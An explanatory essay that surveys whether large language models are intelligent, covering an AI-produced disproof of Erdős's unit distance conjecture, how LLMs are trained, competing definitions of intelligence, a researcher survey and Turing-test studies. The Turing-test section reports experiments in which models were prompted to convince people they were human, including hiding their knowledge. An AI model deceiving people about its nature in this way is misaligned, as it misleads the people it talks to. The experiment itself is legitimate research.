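# Are Large Language Models Intelligent? The Statistical Argument Against and the Charge of Human Exceptionalism

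## The question and the systems it is asked of

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and then usually trained further. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether what these systems can do counts as intelligence, even when no one disputes what the system did, as with a mathematical proof from May 2026.

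OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had settled the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when $n$ points are placed on a plane. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős showed that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. Since $\log\log n$ grows without limit, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements that have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

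The construction treats the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. It then replaces these with number systems of increasingly high degree, which contain many more elements of length one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, checked the argument, shortened it and added individual comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

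None of them doubts the proof, and two wrote that they would accept it for a leading journal without hesitation. They differ on what it shows about the system. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Thomas Bloom was more guarded, calling the construction a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's own and attributing the success to great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had been given a reason to look. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it ("look for a counterexample" would be one hint), and guessed that the list for this proof is fairly short. Jacob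 Tsimerman, by contrast, said that he had once tried and failed to build a counterexample, and warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Aschieri is more sceptical. *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* accepts that the work is sophisticated but holds that the model only combined existing techniques and created no fundamentally new concepts. Melanie Mitchell (2026) recalls in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that critics of earlier LLMs were blunter, dismissing them as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". Anyone who applies that description to the unit distance proof has to say that the system only predicted text, though extremely well.

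Two general positions lie behind these reactions. The first is the statistical argument that LLMs cannot be intelligent because they only learn and apply statistical regularities in text. The second is the argument from performance that intelligence best explains what LLMs do, just as it best explains what other people do. This argument has an ancestor in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some who accept it also charge that denying LLMs are intelligent rests on human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from everything else, in this case in intelligence.

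### How a large language model works

Both positions appeal to how the systems work. An LLM operates on tokens, the pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything on their own. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode features of the token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In steps called attention, each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sporting equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Engineers call this design a transformer.

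At the top of the stack the network produces a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Mitchell uses the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary holds only four words and that the network gives them these invented scores:

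| Next word | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| deserved | 4 | 54.60 | 0.705 |
| expected | 3 | 20.09 | 0.259 |
| wanted | 1 | 2.72 | 0.035 |
| grapes | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The software then picks a word. It can take the most likely one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "expected" comes up about one time in four. It adds the word to the sentence and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. It repeats this hundreds of times to produce a page of output.

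In pre-training, developers run the same computation on existing text, where they already know what comes next. If the sentence continues with "expected", the network gave the right word a probability of only 0.259. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.35, and it would be zero if the network had been certain of the right word. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, contributed to the penalty. A training program then adjusts the parameters to make "expected" slightly more probable in that context. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. The training text for such models comes from web pages, books, video transcripts and any other sources available to the developers, who do not write rules of grammar or facts about professors into the network. One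 point in dispute is how much a network has to capture about grades, students and disappointment to predict such sentences well.

Pre-training alone produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, since documents contain both patterns. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then with human feedback. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

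Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with an automatic test. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass certain checks, and training makes the token sequences that led to success more likely. The goal is now to succeed at the task rather than to match text that people wrote, so a line of working that appears in no document gets the same reward as a familiar one if the answer is right. The network still produces one token at a time, so "next-token predictor" still fairly describes its output format, but it describes the goal of only part of the training.

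Developers have also trained many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on various tasks that involve logic and relations. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so an intermediate result stays available for later steps. The written reasoning behind the unit distance proof is a long example. Shankar noticed that most of it went into attempts to refute the conjecture, which most experts believed, and that it ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics before settling on one and working it out methodically. One line reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Gowers allowed, though, that a lot of additional thought might lie behind each written step, so the transcript may be an incomplete record of how the model reached its result.

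Tools and memory come from ordinary software around the network. A program scans the model's output for commands in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or run code, carries them out and adds the results to the text the model receives next. For memory, the program usually stores notes from earlier sessions and inserts them into later ones, while the network's parameters remain unchanged after training. If the program runs the model in a loop in which it plans, acts and checks the results in pursuit of a goal, developers call the combination an agent.

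### What "the model" refers to

People who say that "the model" is or is not intelligent may mean different things. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, distinguishes five: the base model, the chat-trained model, the agent with tools, the joint system in which people and a model work together, and the deployed product, which may combine several of these. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, defends attributing intelligence to LLM-based systems, but his strongest claims concern agents, joint systems and products. He makes weaker claims about chat-trained models and very few about base models, because the systems differ in their relation to goals. A base model has no goals of its own, a chat-trained model behaves as if it had the goals that training and the prompt impose on it, and an agent with memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals of its own.

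A verdict on one of these systems may not apply to another. If a chatbot multiplies two long numbers by sending them to a calculator, that shows the product can multiply, but not whether the network can. If a base model rambles on after a question, an agent built on it might still answer. A product can also do worse than the network inside it if the company has added a filter that blocks some answers. Mitchell points out that ChatGPT and its rivals are complex software systems and no longer simply language models.

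The unit distance proof must also be credited to the right system. Alon and colleagues write of "an internal model at OpenAI", of "GPT" and of "Chat GPT", as if the names were interchangeable. Their footnote specifies that the internal model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The mathematicians later simplified the argument, so the version that most readers will study is a joint product. OpenAI adds that the model was a general-purpose one, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given special machinery for searching through proof strategies. Credit for the construction therefore belongs to a particular network with its particular training, and does not automatically extend to the consumer chatbot of the same month. One success also does not establish a success rate, since, as Wood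 pointed out, the published result does not show all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Intelligence and its neighbours

The question itself also needs dividing, because people often run five questions together:

- Is the system intelligent? In the functional sense that Gilestro adopts, this asks whether it can achieve goals across many kinds of situation, new ones included.
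- Is it generally intelligent, with enough breadth across domains and enough depth within them?
- Is it human-like in how it reaches its answers and in the mistakes it makes?
- Does it understand what it reads and writes?
- Is it conscious, so that it has experiences of its own?

The answers to these questions can differ. Biologists call octopuses intelligent because they solve novel problems, without supposing that octopuses think as people do. One can call a corporation intelligent without calling it conscious. A system that proves theorems and can do little else would have depth without breadth. The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested that AI tools have something like the reverse. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that he credits them with a "general cleverness", an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised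 means, but denies that this amounts to true intelligence. He proposed the term in December 2025, before the unit distance proof, so he was not assessing that result.

Understanding is harder to separate from intelligence, because we usually say that a person who solves a hard problem has understood it. Mitchell insists that just because LLMs appear to understand language does not mean they understand it as humans do. Gilestro, on the opposite side of the debate, accepts that a sceptic can reasonably grant LLMs functional intelligence and still deny that they understand. He sets aside consciousness and moral status (whether a system's interests count for their own sake) as separate matters that need their own arguments.

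The statistical argument and the argument from performance conflict over intelligence and general intelligence. Human likeness, understanding and consciousness matter to this dispute only when an author makes intelligence depend on them, for instance by holding that a system that does not understand its symbols cannot be intelligent however many problems it solves. That dependence is a premise that needs support. Gilestro asks anyone who relies on such a premise to explain why the missing property is part of intelligence and what evidence would show whether a system has it.

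### Why the answer matters

For scientists, the answer affects which experiments make sense. Mitchell observes that researchers who picture an LLM as an individual mind find it natural to give it an IQ test or use it in place of human participants in a psychology study, while those who picture it as a cultural technology, closer to a library or the printing press, have less reason to do either. The answer also affects trust. People who call someone intelligent expect skill at one task to carry over to similar ones, and Mitchell thinks that expectation is unsafe for today's AI. Finally, the answer affects how people see themselves. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that AI tools now perform many cognitive tasks that only humans used to do. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more mathematical papers with results from an internal model;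 according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, it has since retracted some of them because of mistakes. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes responses from mathematicians. One of them, Nicholas Williams, felt that an era was ending in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart. Another, Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite techniques in two of the new solutions, warned colleagues against retreating to whatever they currently regard as the human qualities in mathematics.

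## What "intelligence" is taken to mean

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers, starting from a list of 72 definitions of intelligence taken from psychology, dictionaries and AI research. The definitions people apply to LLMs measure different things, so a system can do well on one and badly on another.

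### Breadth and depth

In 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that some current AI systems have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes their argument, and commenters quote more of it. The four start from an informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs both breadth and depth, but they set no threshold for either because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on paradigm cases, examples clear enough to classify without a threshold. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it beats every human at arithmetic.

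Paradigm cases settle the two ends of a scale but leave the middle open. Everyone agrees that a person of two metres is tall, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether someone of average height is. LLMs fall in the disputed middle because they handle a huge range of subjects with uneven depth. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, also found the human standard inconsistent, because the four authors define general intelligence by what humans can do yet call it anthropocentric bias to require control of a body, which humans also have.

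### A sum over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. They described it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula. An agent is anything that receives information and acts. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rules that determine its rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In each turn, the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

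One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. Suppose that a correct guess in round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$, so that nobody can earn more than 1 in total. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time. An agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. These totals are the agents' values in that environment. Universal intelligence adds up an agent's values over all environments, after giving each environment a weight:

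$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $\mu$ is one environment in that set.
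- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

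Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter chose these weights to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that people need the same preference to answer IQ test questions correctly. For example, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

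Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure. It would earn a lot of reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations. They were unsure how people would score, and thought they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

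An example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist is perfect in one environment and useless in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1250 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 | 0.0313 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 8 | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.125** | **0.112** |

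The specialist scores higher because A has much more weight than the other two. Swapping the first two complexities, so that A has 5 and B has 3, lowers the specialist's score to 0.031 and leaves the generalist's at 0.112. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

A different description language could produce that swap. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. If the machine has a built-in command for the rules of B, programs that describe B become shorter, just as the word "castling" saves chess players a sentence of explanation. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but had no elegant way to remove the dependence.

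Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious this problem is. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that has the highest possible universal intelligence. They built a set of weights dominated by an environment that gives no further reward once the agent breaks a chosen rule of behaviour, however silly the rule. An agent that plans with these weights will follow the rule to avoid losing all future reward. They also proved that, under suitable changes of weights, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any agent that a computer can run can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ways to pick one, such as requiring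 that it have a short translation program on some other machine, and finds that this only moves the choice to the other machine.

The weights have drawn other criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few below that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore worked on an approximation for practical tests in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

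The informal definition still holds despite these problems, but it is doubtful that a person, an octopus and a chatbot can be placed on one neutral scale, because someone would first have to justify choosing one set of weights over the others.

### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs learn to play an unfamiliar board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. If both started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. If a programmer wrote a winning strategy into a third program, it might play just as well, but its skill would be evidence of the programmer's intelligence.

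Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, report Chollet's complaint that AI researchers switch between two ideas of intelligence, success at particular tasks and the ability to adapt. They compare these ideas with psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that fluid intelligence declines with age while crystallised intelligence increases.

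Both fast learning and built-in knowledge can raise an agent's universal intelligence score. A fast learner loses less reward while it learns, but an agent that starts out with the answers loses none, and the formula deducts nothing for what the agent's designers built in.

Chen and his co-authors do not accept that slow learning implies less intelligence. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. The two may play equally well, but Chollet's definition concerns how they acquired the skill, and the faster learner would probably also be better at picking up a new game.

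### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern in 1904 by a general factor, now known as $g$, together with abilities specific to each task. In the simplest version, person $i$ has this score on test $j$:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's level of the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly results depend on that factor), and $s_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that person on that test. If the scores are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a shape puzzle with a loading of 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to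 estimate the loadings.

Pothos and Widdows cite studies in which scores on such tests predict academic success, job performance and even how long people live. But what $g$ is remains controversial. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the objection that factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the correlations, but cannot rule out other causes that would explain them equally well. Psychologists can avoid this objection by treating $g$ as only a summary of the correlations, but then $g$ no longer explains why anyone does well.

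Either way, $g$ describes how scores vary across people, and scores on the same tests may not be correlated in another population. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not a collection of separate programs, one for number sequences, another for verbal analogies and so on. A computer might be such a collection, and could get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. IQ is also a relative measure, with the human average set at 100, so a chatbot with an IQ of 120 has answered the questions better than most people do. Separate evidence is needed to show that it has the other abilities that usually go with that score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that current models can score above the human average but deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence.

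Researchers could test many models and look for a common factor in their scores. Any factor they found might only reflect that bigger models with more training data do better on most tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that any search for an equivalent of $g$ in AI systems faces the same objection about alternative causes.

### The right process

Legg and Hutter judge an agent's intelligence by how well it performs in a wide range of environments, regardless of how it works inside. A process view also requires the right behaviour to be produced in the right way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends such a view in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that we first understand intelligence from what we do ourselves, and attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something appropriately similar. Producing the same outputs is not enough, since a vast look-up table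 of stored replies could do that too.

If intelligence requires a process that closely matches the human one, an alien that reasoned brilliantly by unfamiliar means would not be intelligent. A weaker requirement rules out only certain processes, such as retrieving a stored reply. It allows for intelligent machines, and applying it to LLMs requires mechanism evidence, meaning evidence about their architecture, training and internal states.

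People may define intelligence by performance for practical reasons. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal discussed by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence by capabilities rather than processes, partly because researchers had little insight into how AI systems worked. It allows that processes may become relevant as that insight improves. The lack of insight limits what we can measure, but a process that nobody can yet observe might still be part of intelligence.

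### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to a calculator, a chess program such as Deep Blue, an octopus, a human infant and a current LLM. Most of the verdicts extend a definition to a case its proponents did not discuss, and several are open to argument.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Octopus | Human infant | Current LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth | No | No | Some breadth, far from the human range | Not yet | Yes, according to Chen and his co-authors; disputed |
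| Universal intelligence | Very low | Very low | Higher, since it learns from rewards | Low where rewards come early, higher where they come late | Unknown; depends on the set-up |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | None | None if programmers supplied the skill | Some | High | Low over its whole training; disputed for learning within a prompt |
| General factor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Needs its own tests and population | Applies only with tests for that age | High scores possible, meaning unclear |
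| Right process | No | No on most versions | Plausible on a weak version, doubtful on a strict one | Yes | Disputed |

An infant can do hardly any of the cognitive tasks that adults can, so it fails Chen and his co-authors' starting definition, even though they use humans as their paradigm. It does very well on Chollet's definition because it learns so much from so little. Legg and Hutter attribute the disagreement about young children to time scale. They reason that an agent may solve a hard problem at once only because of experience, or eventually just by trying a vast number of answers, so intelligence should be judged by how quickly the agent adapts and learns.

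Applying Chollet's definition to an LLM requires deciding whether pre-training counts as experience or prior knowledge. If it is experience, the LLM has needed far more text than any child hears. One might instead compare pre-training to evolution and treat the result as prior knowledge, so that only the examples in a prompt count as experience. But the definition also takes prior knowledge into account, so pre-training still has to be included in the comparison. An LLM's universal intelligence depends on what engineers connect it to. Its parameters do not change after training, so it can learn from rewards only if the surrounding software keeps a record of them in its input.

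Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that octopuses live so differently from us that we struggle to understand their goals. A researcher who does not know an animal's goals cannot judge how well it achieves them.

### Strange intelligence and the case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, think it is a mistake to look for an overall ranking. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. But they deny that anyone can sort all possible goals and environments into types and weight them without making arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. Leike and Hutter found this kind of arbitrariness in a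 measure designed to be independent of human preferences, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it uses the same underlying mechanisms. A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. Humans have gaps too. We cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we fall for optical illusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that neither one bizarre mistake nor one impressive result can settle whether a system has general intelligence.

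Their argument still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. In the example with three environments, the swap could reverse the ranking only because each agent beat the other in at least one environment. How much a single number leaves out also depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case rests on the claim that many of these correlations are weak, which researchers can test by measuring them.

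Some people go further and argue that there is no such thing as "general intelligence", even in humans. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people are predisposed to perform a number of specific intellectual operations rather than an all-purpose one. *Turing cycles*, a blog post written in reply to Chen and his co-authors, warns against treating intelligence as one sort of thing. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and suggests that AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

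Chen and his co-authors call this view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They assume that humans have general intelligence and think that Turing would have assumed it too. In the comments on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran questions this step, which he considers the important one. Turing had a precise idea of universality in computation, in which a universal machine, given a description of any other Turing machine, can do whatever that machine does. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

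If Gardner is right, no single inner capacity explains why people are good at so many things. Intelligence can still be defined by breadth and depth, because a collection of separate abilities can be large or small, and a person has far more abilities than a calculator. But it becomes unsafe to infer one ability from another, an inference Mitchell also distrusts in today's AI. A good lawyer can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but we would have to test whether a system with a different combination of abilities can too.

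### What researchers mean by it

Højer and colleagues collected 303 complete survey responses through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025. Most respondents were academics, with the largest groups in natural language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. They marked which criteria were relevant to their own notion of intelligence and which ones current LLM-based systems lacked.

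| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

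Generalisation and adaptability, which are close to Chollet's concerns, ranked near the top. Goal achievement, which is central to Legg and Hutter's definition, ranked eighth.

29% of respondents agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and 40% agreed that future systems based on similar technology will be. More respondents called ants intelligent than LLM-based chatbots, but fewer called amoebas intelligent than chatbots. Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86% disagreeing that current systems are intelligent. Of all respondents, 62% thought that no existing test adequately measures intelligence.

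The respondents were self-selected and mostly Western, and they had to give yes-or-no answers on criteria that some of them regarded as matters of degree. They were judging the systems of late 2024 and had not seen the unit distance proof, so the survey cannot show how many would still say that LLMs lack reasoning.

Survey respondents at different career stages chose much the same criteria for intelligence, yet about 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. If the two groups understood the criteria in the same way, they disagreed about the systems rather than about what intelligence means. Højer and colleagues caution that they may have understood the criteria differently, since words such as "reasoning" also lack clear definitions.

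### Which disagreements are verbal

One way to find out whether a dispute is verbal is to fix a definition and see whether the dispute disappears. If Chen and his co-authors agreed with Chollet about how much text an LLM needs and what it can do afterwards, but still disagreed about whether inefficient learning makes it less intelligent, their dispute would be about what the word means. Two people who know everything about how a network produces its answers could also have a verbal dispute, if one reserves "intelligent" for human-like processes and the other applies it to anything that performs well enough.

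The choice of definition can still have consequences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and evaluates it. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work" and so gives no weight to work without economic value. People who argue over such a definition may be disagreeing about which abilities are worth admiring or building, which a dictionary can't settle.

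Other disagreements remain even when both sides accept the same definition. People who judge intelligence by breadth and depth may still disagree about whether a model can solve problems unlike any in its training data. People who accept Chollet's definition would still have to find out how well the model learns a new task from a few examples, and those who hold a weak process view would have to find out whether it works out its answers or retrieves them.

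The statistical argument comes in both kinds. Someone making it may use "intelligence" in a sense that excludes large language models whatever they do. The unit distance proof is then no evidence against the argument, but the argument also does not contradict anyone who uses the word to mean performance. Or they may claim that large language models, because of how they are built, will fail on problems unlike their training text, and the proof is relevant evidence about that claim.

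## Inferring intelligence from performance

The argument from performance starts with what a system does and leaves how it works for later. Turing (1950) gave the best-known early version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he tried to avoid disputes over definitions. He reasoned that if "machine" and "think" have their ordinary meanings, an opinion poll could settle whether machines can think. He found that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

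### The imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and most researchers now use a version in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

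Everything passes through a keyboard, so looks and voices don't count. Turing saw no reason to mark a machine down for failing in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost anything people do. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Because instant, error-free addition would reveal a machine, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100.

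Turing admitted that this puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a computer would do just as badly, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail because it is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. He therefore treated a pass as enough, even though a failure would prove little.

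Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing expected the use of words to change so much by the end of the twentieth century that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but people still dispute that machines think. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that he also expected computers to play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have less than a 70% chance of spotting them after five minutes of questions.

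### GPT-4.5 against human witnesses

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a simpler version of the test online, in which each interrogator talked to a single witness and decided whether it was a person. With the best prompt, GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen then moved to the harder three-party design, in which the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person.

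For the experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then named one of them as the human. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. An interrogator who guessed at random would name the machine as the human half the time.

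The prompts mattered a great deal. A minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also included useful background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who knows little about the world, mostly replies in fewer than five words, uses some slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The software delayed every message to imitate reading and typing.

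| System | Picked as the human, overall | By undergraduates | By Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that spots key words and turns them into stock questions. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could tell a person from a weak machine, and they could. But when the machine was GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

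This is a striking result about imitation, but the same table gives a reason to doubt that the game measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 falls from 73% to 36% without the laconic teenager persona, and nobody would say that removing the persona halves its intelligence. Jones and Bergen see little point in asking whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That answers the question of credit, but it doesn't explain why a test of intelligence should depend so heavily on manner.

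Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they mostly weren't looking for intelligence. Some took ELIZA for a person because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the most reliable signs of a real human was that the witness didn't know something, so a knowledgeable machine has to hide its knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a system seems. They argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because in each game it has to seem more human than an actual person. But a model can also win because the person seems less human for a superficial reason, such as writing too formally.

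Rapaport argues that there are many similar Turing tests rather than a single one, and that their results depend on the judges. A credulous judge chats amiably and takes the replies at face value, as people do when they accept an AI summary at the top of their search results. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 2025 test were lay people with five minutes and no reward for getting it right, and Jones and Bergen suggest repeating it with longer games, experts and incentives. Knowledge of LLMs did not consistently help their interrogators, although it had helped in 2023. Their result greatly weakens the old argument that no machine could manage ordinary conversation well enough to pass for a person, but showing that GPT-4.5 was intelligent would take another kind of evidence.

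### The argument in *Nature*

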